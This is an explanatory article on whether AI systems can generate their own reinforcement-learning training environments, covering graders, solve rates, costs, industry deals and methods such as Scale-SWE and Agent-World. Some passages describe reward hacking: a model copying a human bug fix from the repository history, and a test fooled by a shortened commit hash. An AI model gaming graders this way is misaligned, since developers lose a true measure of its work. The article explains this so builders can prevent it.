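# Whether automated AI researchers could generate their own training environments and tasks

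## What are training environments, and why does it matter who makes them?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks set by its developers, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model makes these attempts in a training environment, an artificial setting such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a booking website.

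Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of training environments to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since added environments involving spreadsheets, customer databases, web browsing and much else. Start-ups, data vendors and the labs' own teams build these environments, and they struggle to make more without lowering the quality. If AI systems could do that work well, models might go on improving without waiting for people to build environments. If they can't, progress outside a few fields depends on how fast people can build them, or on how fast AI enters real jobs and learns there.

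### One task from start to finish

For example, a training environment can be built from a code repository, the files that make up a piece of software, saved when it contained a bug that made some of the project's automatic tests fail. The model is told to fix the bug, and it can search the files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, a program runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

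The *environment* is whatever determines which actions the model can take and what effect they have, which here means the operating system, the files and the tools. The *task* is the instruction to fix this bug together with a *grader*, in this case the tests. For other tasks, the grader may be a second language model that marks the work against a list of criteria. One environment can hold many tasks. An imitation of Excel might support hundreds, while a coding environment often holds only one, since setting up another repository takes little work. People in the industry often use "environment" to mean both the environment and its tasks.

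One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. The model learns very little from a single rollout, so the training software has it attempt the same bug many times and compares the results. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The simplest version of a common method weights each rollout by its score minus that average, so the two successes get +0.75, the six failures get −0.25, and the model shifts towards whatever it did in the successful attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug.

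This is why builders care so much about the *solve rate*, the share of rollouts that succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of around 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. (At a true solve rate of 2 per cent, 64 rollouts have about a 73 per cent chance of including a success.) A developer might also discard a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Successful training therefore makes tasks too easy to be useful, and somebody has to keep supplying harder ones. The choice and order of tasks is called the *curriculum*, and it is usually arranged so that difficulty rises with the model's ability.

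The score can also be misleading. If the builder was careless, the repository's history includes the later version in which a human engineer fixed the bug. A model that finds this version can copy the fix, pass the tests and score 1, so training rewards it for copying. This is called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

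The bug may be a real one that engineers have already fixed and a contractor has packaged as a task. Alternatively, an AI system could plant a bug in working code and write a test that detects it, which makes the task *synthetic*. A company could also let a model work on its live software and record what the model changed and whether engineers accepted the change. These records are *deployment data*, and some firms already have them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use its users' activity to build training tasks. AI systems can produce synthetic tasks as fast as their computers can run, but deployment data arrives only as fast as people use the product and react to it.

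### An early statement of the problem

Before there was a market for training environments, people already worried that environments could hold AI back. Ngo (2020) asked in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* which environments would lead a learning system to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. Ngo's "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments would work, given a large enough model and enough training. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, and that in most environments training gets stuck at narrow, specialised skills.

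Ngo leaned towards taking hard paths seriously, mainly because of the field's record. Researchers had repeatedly picked a game that seemed to demand general intelligence (chess, then Go, then StarCraft) and trained a system to win at it, but the resulting system was good only at that game. The fact that humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their surroundings shows that a suitable environment exists, but not how unusual it is, because any creature able to raise this objection must have come from surroundings that worked.

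A commenter on Ngo's post objected that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good Go simulator, and asked whether the field would ever have so much computing power that inventing hard enough tasks became its main problem. Ngo granted that the claim was much weaker as a description of 2020 and said it was about the coming decades. Ngo asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. Ngo also accepted that GPT-3, a language model that had learned a surprising range of abilities from text alone, was a reason to think environments mattered less.

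The commenter's sceptical question now reads like a fair description of the industry. Barber and Denain call the creation of environments and tasks a key bottleneck, though it differs somewhat from the one Ngo described. Their interviewees mostly know what they want but struggle to produce enough of it at a decent standard. That is a shortage of skilled labour, which AI labour might relieve. Ngo was concerned that nobody knows which environments produce general ability, and more builders would help with that only if they could also work out what to build.

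### Two scenarios

Forecasters who expect AI to become broadly superhuman disagree about where it will do its learning.

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems take over AI research and improve the next generation of AI systems, so progress accelerates without a large increase in computing hardware. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known narrative of this scenario and follows a fictional company named OpenBrain. Early in the story, OpenBrain still relies on people and pays billions of dollars for recordings of them solving long tasks. By March 2027, three huge data centres full of AI copies are producing synthetic training data. Then a new model, Agent-3, automates coding, and OpenBrain can "quickly churn out high-quality training environments" for the skills Agent-3 still lacks, such as coordinating large teams and judging which experiments are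 worth running, known as research taste. An older environment gave the model some processors and instructions for an experiment. A new one gives a thousand copies a few hundred processors, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, and awards higher scores for more impressive results.

That step takes up only a few lines of a long story, but much of the story depends on it. It assumes that an AI able to write any software can also design good practice tasks, which is a separate skill. It also requires a way to grade whether work is "impressive", and *AI 2027* assumes that models have by then become good judges of work with no clear right answer. If both assumptions hold, AIs surpass people at every task within the year. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, describes the situation as a data centre full of superintelligences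 in an otherwise unchanged world. The team's dates have since moved somewhat later. *AI 2040* (2026), a plan that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues recommend to governments, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive.

In the other scenario, AI becomes capable job by job, as people put it to work. For example, a model starts handling insurance claims and does a mediocre job. Its mistakes, and the reactions of customers and supervisors, become training data for a better version. The same process then has to happen in sales, logistics and hospitals. Progress could still be quick, because copies of one model can pool what they learn in a way that human employees cannot. But its speed depends on how soon firms adopt AI and whether they agree to share their records.

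The first scenario depends on self-made practice in a way that its critics and its defenders can both accept. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the software-only singularity, another name for the software intelligence explosion, as progress from a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data "that is at least not synthetic". So the stock of human data stays about where it is. Current models, meanwhile, acquire many of their skills through scored practice, and they use tasks up as they improve. Speed up AI research tenfold and, other things equal, a set of tasks that would have lasted a year lasts about five weeks. Human builders can't work ten times faster, and customers don't react ten times faster either. The practice has to come from somewhere that keeps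 pace with the machines, and environments that AI makes for itself are the main candidate. (The chief alternative is a new kind of learner that needs far less practice in the first place.)

Several people have publicly endorsed the data-centre view. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with little chance of competing.

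On the other side, *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that hard-won contact with the real world is the only source of the problems an AI would need to practise on. Reed credits earlier versions of this view to Herbie Bradley, who objects to treating AI labs as if they could improve with no outside help, and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), argues that code and mathematics are easy to simulate, but that almost every white-collar job involves other people, who are not easy to simulate. Erdil is a milder doubter, giving a probability of around 20 per cent to the explosion that Kokotajlo thinks more likely than not.

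Patel no longer belongs on that list. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cited the speed of AI's recent advance in mathematics as a major reason for a change of mind. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. None of these odds directly estimates whether AI can make its own environments, because they also reflect beliefs about computing power, diminishing returns and many other factors.

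### Three kinds of shortage, three phases

The phrase "AI will run out of data" can refer to several problems. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three.

A developer short on *quantity* needs more of the same kind of data it already has, such as more bug-fixing tasks at the present level of difficulty. A developer short on *quality* has data that covers the right skill but at too low a standard, so it needs harder bugs or better worked solutions. A developer short on *coverage* has no data showing the skill at all. For example, it may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

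Forethought then splits the future into three phases. First, developers scale up present methods until AI matches people at AI research. Then comes the software intelligence explosion, when ability at AI research climbs steeply and ability at remote jobs may lag well behind. Broad deployment follows, as AI learns thousands of particular occupations from data about them. The shortages fall unevenly across the phases, in Forethought's assessment:

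| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger-scale training on text | Same as for quantity | Plenty of code, far less that demonstrates research taste; developers may have to construct data for most parts of the work |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Improvement gets harder once data surpasses the best that human experts can supply | New AI-made techniques have no human literature behind them |
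| Broad deployment | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | AI companies begin without data on how to do most jobs |

Forethought is less confident about the first phase than its essay's title suggests, and allows that shortages might cause a significant delay. It expects a slowdown in the second phase, but would be surprised if this made the explosion take more than twice as long. These are one organisation's judgements, and no experiment supports the factor of two.

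### Two questions that often run together

"Can AI make its own training environments?" is two questions. The first two phases depend on whether AI can make the tasks that would improve it at AI research, and the third depends on whether it can make the tasks that would teach it every other job.

The first looks easier because an AI company already does AI research. If its model designs bad experiments, the company can see them fail, build training tasks around the failures and try the improved model on real research the same day. As Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the field also has measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Patel was answering Cindy Wu, who had objected that finding measures a model can't game is most of the difficulty, and that saying AI will automate the data skips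 over it. That dispute is unresolved, but both sides can test their claims by experiment. This is harder in fields that depend on patients or juries, which a data centre doesn't have. An AI that invents a task about persuading a jury has no real jury against which to check the task's grader.

AI may be able to make its own research tasks but not convincing tasks for most other work, and much of the disagreement is about what would happen then. Reed expects a system that excels on its own tests and disappoints outside them. Forethought expects AI researchers to use the head start to invent a learner so efficient that it needs only a modest amount of real-world data. If AI can't make even the research tasks, the explosion has to wait for people to supply them, unless the more efficient learner arrives first by some other route. An experiment in which a model writes its own coding problems and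 gets better at coding is therefore evidence about whether AI can make research tasks, but hardly any evidence about whether the same model could teach itself to run a hospital ward.

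## Who makes training environments today, and how much of the work does AI do?

Many of the companies that sell training environments are small and new. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) counted more than 35 of them, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some build imitations of websites, while others specialise in software engineering or office programs. Larger data firms such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mostly human-labelled examples, have also entered the market. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main attraction of these larger firms is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than a lab could hire for it. Labs also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training plans secret. Companies such as Salesforce are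 natural partners for imitating their own software because they know its oddities best.

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave most of the following prices in early 2026. The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis.

| What a lab buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Imitation of a website | About $20,000 |
| Imitation of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
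| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

A lab pays roughly four or five times as much for exclusive use. It can keep an imitation of Slack for later models, but it must replace tasks as models master them. A $300,000 imitation used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

Total spending is harder to pin down. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In the undated *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use suppliers, and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold comes to $450 million, less than half of what Anthropic reportedly discussed. The two figures don't strictly conflict,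 because Wing left out other kinds of supplier and a company may discuss a budget without spending it.

The difficulty of maintaining quality, rather than a lack of money, seems to limit supply. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is hard, though finding them isn't especially hard. Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard was holding back the company's revenue. The first version of a grader rarely prevents cheating, so builders go through many rounds of letting models try to exploit it and then fixing it.

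### What people do and what AI does

A medical environment needs engineers to build an imitation of a patient-records system, and doctors to describe the workflow, design the tasks, write the expected answers and specify how to score an attempt. Kourabi and Patel report that in January 2026 people still wrote most rubrics, the lists of criteria that a judging model uses to score attempts. A few start-ups were trying to have models write rubrics, but labs were mainly buying human-made ones.

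AI does more of the work in coding. Software can collect old bug fixes from public repositories, have a language model work out how to install each project, and run the project's tests to confirm that the task works. Kourabi and Patel expect that labs automate production in this way. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Human programmers wrote the projects, made the mistakes and fixed them, and automation only turned the results into tasks. This saves a great deal of labour, but it can produce only as many good tasks as there are suitable fixes that people have already written.

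AI also builds many bad environments. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone who imitates a website will "vibe code" it (let an AI write the software with little checking), and that the buggy result is useless for training. Another interviewee asked how a lab can know that its contractors aren't "just using LLMs" (large language models) for work they were hired to do themselves. If labs can't reliably tell, some of the tasks they buy as human expertise are already partly AI-made, and any count based on purchase records would understate AI's share.

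By early 2026, AI was already doing much of the work of building training environments, while people still made most of the decisions about what a task should teach and whether it works. The interviewees considered the ability to make those decisions scarcer than the ability to build environments. They said that writing good tasks depends less on machine-learning skill than on knowledge of the subject, long experience with the best models, and a sense of how people use a product.

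### The case against cheap tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that if a lab used AI to make millions of tasks for almost nothing, it would lose more than it saved. They published the essay through their start-up, Mechanize, which builds software-engineering environments.

The calculation starts from tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write. In August 2025 a rollout on a demanding task used about 100,000 tokens. That number was growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 within a year. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sold for $15 per million output tokens. A lab that uses its computers for training can't use them to serve customers at the same time, so the essay treats the selling price as the cost:

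- 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout
- $7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run
- $480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's life

The figure of 64 comes from DeepSeek's training of its R1 model, and Erdil and colleagues consider five reuses a conservative number. With the 100,000-token rollouts of the time, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 in all, close to the $500 or so per task that labs should already be spending, according to the essay.

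These results depend heavily on the price of a token. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a much lower estimate a month later, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Greenblatt put a long rollout at $0.10 to $1 and allowed for 100 to 1,000 of them, so a run costs between $10 and $1,000 per task. Customers pay more than it costs to run the computers, and the selling price is the right figure only if the lab could really have sold all those extra tokens. On the other hand, prices at the top of the market have gone up. Greenblatt more recently put Anthropic's Mythos at around $50 per million output tokens, at which Mechanize's method gives $1,600 per run and $8,000 over five. (Barber and Denain also quote the $2,400, but they took it from Mechanize, so it isn't independent support.)

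Erdil and colleagues say that tasks and computing power are complements, so skimping on one wastes the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a cheap task costs $100 and half of such tasks are usable, while a careful one costs $1,500 and nine in ten are usable. If the lab also spends $2,400 on computing for every task, each usable task costs $5,000 by the cheap route and about $4,300 by the careful one. If computing costs only $100 per task, the cheap route is much less expensive, at $400 per usable task against about $1,800.

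But the lab doesn't have to train on every task it receives. Suppose eight trial rollouts, costing $60 in total, are enough to expose a broken task. Then the lab pays $160 for each cheap candidate, discards half, and spends the $2,400 only on the rest. Each usable task now costs $2,720, which again makes cheap tasks the better value. Erdil and colleagues have a partial answer. They also say that mass-produced tasks resemble each other and give the model weaker feedback, and removing broken tasks won't make the remaining ones more varied. It is also doubtful that a trial can reliably expose broken tasks when no person has written the answers.

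The essay objects to poor tasks. It assumes that good ones would come from full-time human specialists working for months, which was reasonable in August 2025. If an AI could do the specialists' job, the same arithmetic would justify spending heavily on AI labour for each task. At $50 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 20 million tokens of design, testing and repair, which is forty times the length of the long rollout in Mechanize's calculation.

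Mechanize predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models, and that they would move away from generated tasks and cheap contractors. Barber and Denain's prices date from about halfway through that year, when most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. The top of that range was only just approaching the predicted price, and $2,400 of computing was still more than labs usually paid for the task itself. Greenblatt agreed with the forecast's direction but thought it overstated average spending by perhaps ten times or more. A tenfold cut gives a few hundred dollars, which is also within the range the interviewees reported. The second prediction has fared worse. By August 2026 Greenblatt was describing an industry that used AI labour heavily to build its environments, though another event that month suggested that good human builders had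 become very valuable.

### Google's deal with Mechanize

In early August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating with Mechanize. SiliconANGLE relayed the story in *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), writing that Google would pay around $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology and would hire some of its experts. Such a licence would let Mechanize license the same technology to others. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, put the sum at more than $1.5 billion.

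Google completed its deal with Mechanize by 12 September. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report also based on Business Insider, describes it as an acquisition of talent. Tamay Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, more than ten engineers reportedly followed, and Mechanize carries on under a new chief executive. The report doesn't give the final price or say whether Google took the licence discussed in August. Investors had valued the whole company at $500 million earlier in the year.

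At $2,000 each, $1.5 billion would buy 750,000 tasks. Google evidently wanted something it couldn't buy as individual tasks, most likely people who know how to design environments, and it wanted them before its competitors could get them. AI does a larger share of environment-building in coding than in any other field, and Google had capable models and plenty of engineers. If AI had already made skilled human designers unnecessary in coding, it is hard to see why Google would want these designers so badly. The deal is much weaker evidence about whether AI could do their work a year or two later.

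In its founding announcement, Mechanize bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", but its best-known staff now work for a company that could use their skills for either purpose.

### Human experts or AI labour?

The talks came up almost at once in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, recorded the day after Business Insider's story. Patel asked what had made models so much better since GPT-3. His answer gave much of the credit to a data industry worth tens of billions of dollars, which had spent years turning the judgement of programmers, lawyers and other experts into environments and worked examples. As evidence of what this expertise is worth, he pointed out that Google was about to pay "close to $2 billion" for Mechanize. (Press reports gave a lower figure, and SiliconANGLE lists Patel among Mechanize's investors.)

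Greenblatt doubted that the amount of human labour had mattered so much. He suggested that removing the last two doublings in expert-made data wouldn't make a huge difference. He thought environments had improved since 2024 mainly because labs had learned which ones they want and how to structure them. He also said that labs were using "huge amounts of AI labor" to build them, though he gave no figure, and that AIs are pretty good at the job once they have some idea of what the environment should be.

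The price of Mechanize is consistent with both Patel's view and Greenblatt's. If Google was paying for knowledge of what to build, that knowledge belonged to human experts, as Patel says. But Greenblatt considers this kind of knowledge decisive, and a small team that has it can direct many AI workers. The two views differ only on what happens when the number of human experts stops growing.

Greenblatt then applied Patel's market reasoning to computing. If prices show what drives progress, he said, computing drives it far more than data, because labs spend something like 10 or 20 times as much on computing. He was guessing at the ratio, which he said varies by company. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5 per cent of GDP, yet the economy would halt without it.

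Patel is right that a company can depend heavily on an input that takes a small share of its spending. Economists have a rule that if a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of the budget roughly equals the percentage by which output falls when that input falls by 1 per cent. At 10 to 1, data takes about 9 per cent of the combined budget, and at 20 to 1 about 5 per cent, so losing 1 per cent of the data would reduce output by about 0.09 or 0.05 per cent. But the rule covers only small changes, so it doesn't apply to Greenblatt's two missing doublings, which would leave a quarter of the data.

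What happens then depends on how well computing can replace data. In a standard formula, where *C* is computing, *D* is data and *s* is data's share of the budget, output is

*Y = C*^(1−*s*) × *D*^*s*.

If *D* is cut to a quarter of its level, output falls by 7 per cent when *s* is 5 per cent and by 12 per cent when *s* is 9 per cent. That would support Greenblatt's view. If training instead needs data and computing in fixed proportions, as Mechanize's Ferrari comparison suggests, output falls by 75 per cent. Both results are compatible with the same budget, so we can't tell from the budget which is true.

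The available budget figures are poor anyway. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The ratio is about 19 to 1, but it compares one company's computing bill with another company's possible purchases. A more basic problem is that when a lab has an AI build an environment, the cost appears in its accounts as computing. If AI took over all of this work, recorded spending on data would collapse, and someone reading the accounts might wrongly conclude that environments no longer mattered.

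The oil analogy has its own weakness. The economy would stop without oil because nothing could replace it quickly. Patel and Greenblatt disagree about whether anything can replace human experts, so the analogy can't help decide that question.

Patel's better argument was that making GPT-3.5 good at coding in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. That seems right, but GPT-3.5 was also much too weak to build environments. Human experts may have been indispensable for the first good coding environments but much less so for later ones, because models can now extend what the experts made. Fields that don't yet have good environments may still depend on human experts as much as coding did in 2022.

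Greenblatt described an experiment that would test this more directly. A lab would build two versions of its post-training, the stage that includes RL. Mythos 5 would build one with today's methods, data from the internet and very little help from human experts. The other would use the inferior methods of 2024 and a great many experts. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well, but he noted that it's unclear whether Mythos could produce a model more capable than itself this way.

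Patel is running a different experiment with Jerry Han, a college student. They are training models on the best data of 2026 using the best methods of each year since 2019, and also applying today's methods to each year's data. This should show how far better data has helped in general. It won't isolate human expertise, because Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement in the text used for early training to better filtering, which researchers can study with computers and no expert contributors at all. (Patel agreed that this was closer to automated engineering.)

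### When AI could do most of the building

In a September 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt roughly forecast when AI could build high-quality environments mostly by itself, with people only offering suggestions. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of such environments, and put three question marks after the guess. On that estimate, an AI would need a *task horizon* of at least 24 hours at 80 per cent reliability, meaning that it succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours of work, or three ordinary working days. Greenblatt thought this was maybe three years away, around September 2028.

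Two things complicate comparing the forecast with the task horizons measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. A model's horizon is longer at 50 per cent reliability than at 80 per cent, so the forecast can look fulfilled before it is. The trend that Greenblatt was extending also concerns self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify. Building a good environment is neither self-contained nor easy to verify, because the builder has to work out what a model would learn from it, and a subtle flaw may show up only after training. Greenblatt expected performance on easily checked tasks to run ahead of usefulness in real work.

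In the post, he wrote that AIs seemed likely to struggle to build good environments on their own. In the interview eleven months later, he called them pretty good at it, given some direction, which is close to his earlier definition of mostly autonomous work. He also told Patel that an AI can learn a large body of code in under an hour about as well as a person does in a few weeks, but that it then levels off well short of someone who has worked on that code for two years. A builder probably needs that person's depth of knowledge to think of a hard, realistic task in an old, complicated program.

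Greenblatt didn't expect a sudden change when AI reaches the 24-hour mark. AI can help people build mediocre environments long before it can build excellent ones alone, so the benefit comes gradually. He argued that some of it had already come, since better environments were probably behind much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He also argued that environments must keep improving just for AI to advance at its usual rate. He accepted that AIs making their own training environments could in principle accelerate progress, but didn't expect this to have much effect on AI progress overall. A reader of the post found this odd because it seemed such a plausible route to self-improvement.

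A gradual improvement in AI's ability might lead to a late surge in the supply of environments, because most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few things that people were still doing. Suppose human working hours limit the number of environments, and AI takes over a fraction *a* of the hours each one needs. The same people can then finish 1/(1−*a*) times as many. Output doubles when AI does half the work, rises tenfold at 90 per cent, and rises a hundredfold at 99 per cent.

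Those last few things are likely to include quality control, which Barber and Denain's interviewees already find hardest to expand. If checking takes a fifth of the human hours and AI can't do any of it, the same human hours could produce at most five times as many environments, however quickly AI does everything else. To supply AI research running at ten times its present speed, AI would have to do all of the building and half of the checking.

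## How does a model build a working environment?

Developers can get AI to build environments in three main ways. An AI system can turn existing material, such as a software project's history, into tasks (*mined* environments). It can write a program that behaves like a real service, with a database, rules, and tools for reading and changing the records (*programmed* environments). Or a language model can act as the environment, writing the replies it predicts the real one would give (*simulated* environments).

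| Method | Reliability | Cost | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | The material is real, but the instructions and tests may disagree | Each project needs its own working installation | Only work that people have recorded |
| Programmed | The same action has the same effect every time, but the rules may differ from the real service's | Expensive to write and debug, cheap to run | Any service a model can program, though usually a simplified one |
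| Simulated | The model may invent facts or contradict itself | Little to build, but every reply uses a language model | Almost anything that fits into text |

Researchers have well-established methods for checking whether an environment works, but only preliminary ones for checking whether it resembles the real thing, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). For example, a simulated booking system can run without errors and still give refunds that no hotel would allow.

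### Turning old code changes into tasks

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a *pull request*, which contains the new code and often a description. An accepted pull request therefore records the project before and after an improvement. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a system that built 100,000 coding tasks from 6 million pull requests. Language models first removed trivial changes and unsuitable projects, such as tutorials, which left about a million requests. Three AI agents (language models that can act on a computer) then divided the work of building the tasks.

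The *environment builder* starts with a copy of the project in a container, an isolated operating system that other computers can copy and run. It reads the installation notes, installs the necessary libraries, runs the project's tests and tries to fix any errors. Its instructions forbid editing the project's files to get rid of an error. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues built containers for at most ten pull requests per project. They tried each remaining pull request in the nearest existing container and dropped those that didn't run.

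The *test writer* reads the human programmer's change and writes two to ten tests for it. It runs them first on the finished code, where all must pass, and then on the code from before the change, where all must fail. The project's existing tests must pass both times, which guards against repairs that break something else.

The *problem writer* reads the change and the tests, then writes a bug report as a user who doesn't know the solution. It needs the tests because they may call a new function by a name that nobody could guess. If the original description is missing or vague, the problem writer is prompted to look at the change and "hallucinate the likely error message", so some of the reported symptoms may never have occurred. Finally, a script deletes the project's later history, including the human fix.

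Four doctoral students audited 100 of the tasks and found 94 valid. At that rate, about 6,000 of the 100,000 are faulty, though with such a small sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,000 to 12,000. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a faulty mined task in which the bug report requires checking a full commit hash, the long code that identifies a saved version of a project, but the first seven characters are enough to pass the test.

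To test whether the tasks were useful for training, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 of them five times each, and kept the 71,498 attempts that passed every test. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to imitate those attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems chosen by people, rose from 22 to 64 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 73.1 per cent. Because the smaller model learned from a stronger one, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could surpass its teacher by practising on such tasks.

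The same procedure gave lower scores with two older collections. Training on SWE-Gym, which has 2,400 real tasks from 11 projects, gave 54.8 per cent, and training on SWE-smith, which has 50,000 synthetic tasks from 128 projects, gave 54.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real data is more effective than mass-produced data. But the scores for the two older collections differ by one problem out of 500, so SWE-Gym's real tasks had no clear advantage. Scale-SWE also draws on about forty times as many projects as SWE-smith, and that variety could explain its higher score even if real bugs are no better for training than synthetic ones.

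Synthetic bugs don't require a project to have a recorded fix. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system that alters working code, either by fixed rules or with a language model, runs tests to confirm that the code is broken, and writes a matching bug report. Undoing the alteration repairs the code, so the system already has the answer. Planting a realistic range of bugs is difficult. Zhao and colleagues found that SWE-smith contains a disproportionate number of simple logic errors, while Scale-SWE covers ten types of bug much more evenly.

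### Letting a language model play the environment

Keeping thousands of projects installed and ready to run takes a lot of computing. *daVinci-Env* discusses SWE-World, which avoids this by replacing the containers with models trained to predict what a command would return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single model that imitates seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and the command line.

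*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) includes the instructions for one such simulator. They tell the model that it is the environment, that it mustn't help the agent, and that it should return the errors a real system would. The model can consult rules and examples reconstructed from recordings of the real environment, the current state of the session, and a memory of what it has already shown. Without that memory, a file might appear in one listing and vanish from the next. If the agent opens a file whose contents the model can't determine, the model makes up plausible contents and records its uncertainty.

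In AI research, running an experiment may take far longer than proposing it. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes training in which a language model reads the agent's solution and predicts the result. The training software uses the predicted scores as it would real ones. The predictor and the agent start from the same base model, so they may share its errors. If that model wrongly predicts that a trick improves results, the agent may propose the trick and the predictor may reward it, with no real experiment to correct either.

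*The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) objects more generally that an accurate simulator must learn from real data. A lab that wants to simulate chemical synthesis still has to collect results from real chemistry. A simulator can spread a limited set of recordings over many more practice attempts, but it has to extrapolate to situations the recordings never covered. Systems trained entirely in learned simulators also often fail outside them. *EnvACE* (2026), which trains one model both to act and to write the environment's replies, gives the usual reason for accepting these risks: environments that really run are expensive to build and expand.

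### Agent-World from start to finish

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out to make such environments cheaply. They reject simulating environments with language models because the models make up facts. Their system instead built 1,978 programmed environments containing 19,822 tools, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, doing most of the building.

Each environment begins with a theme, such as hotels or email. The themes come from documentation in open datasets, documents in which companies specify the software they want, and descriptions of real services on Smithery, a public directory of tools for AI systems. An agent searches the web for data on the theme and saves it as files. The first result is often small and simple, so the system sends the agent back several times to add more.

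A coding agent then reads the files and writes the tools as Python functions, with tests for each. The system keeps a tool if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. This threshold is low, especially since the same agent wrote the tests. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that generated environments may contain impossible states and inconsistent rules, and a tool that fails two in five of its tests could easily introduce either.

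The hotel environment has room details for a small group of hotels in Hangzhou, larger tables of hotels and cities, and an empty list of bookings. Its six tools find a place, search for hotels, load more results, show a hotel's details, list facilities and book a room. Booking adds a record to the bookings list, so a grader can use the list to check afterwards whether the model booked the right room.

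Dong and colleagues describe six environments in detail, and in the other five a model can only look things up. The email environment contains 2,000 invented messages and no way to send one, although the tool catalogue it is based on includes sending and moving mail. The calendar can't create an event. A model can practise finding a meeting in this calendar, but it can't learn what happens when it moves one. (Some environments in the collection do allow changes. In one example, a model verifies a shopper's identity and submits a return.)

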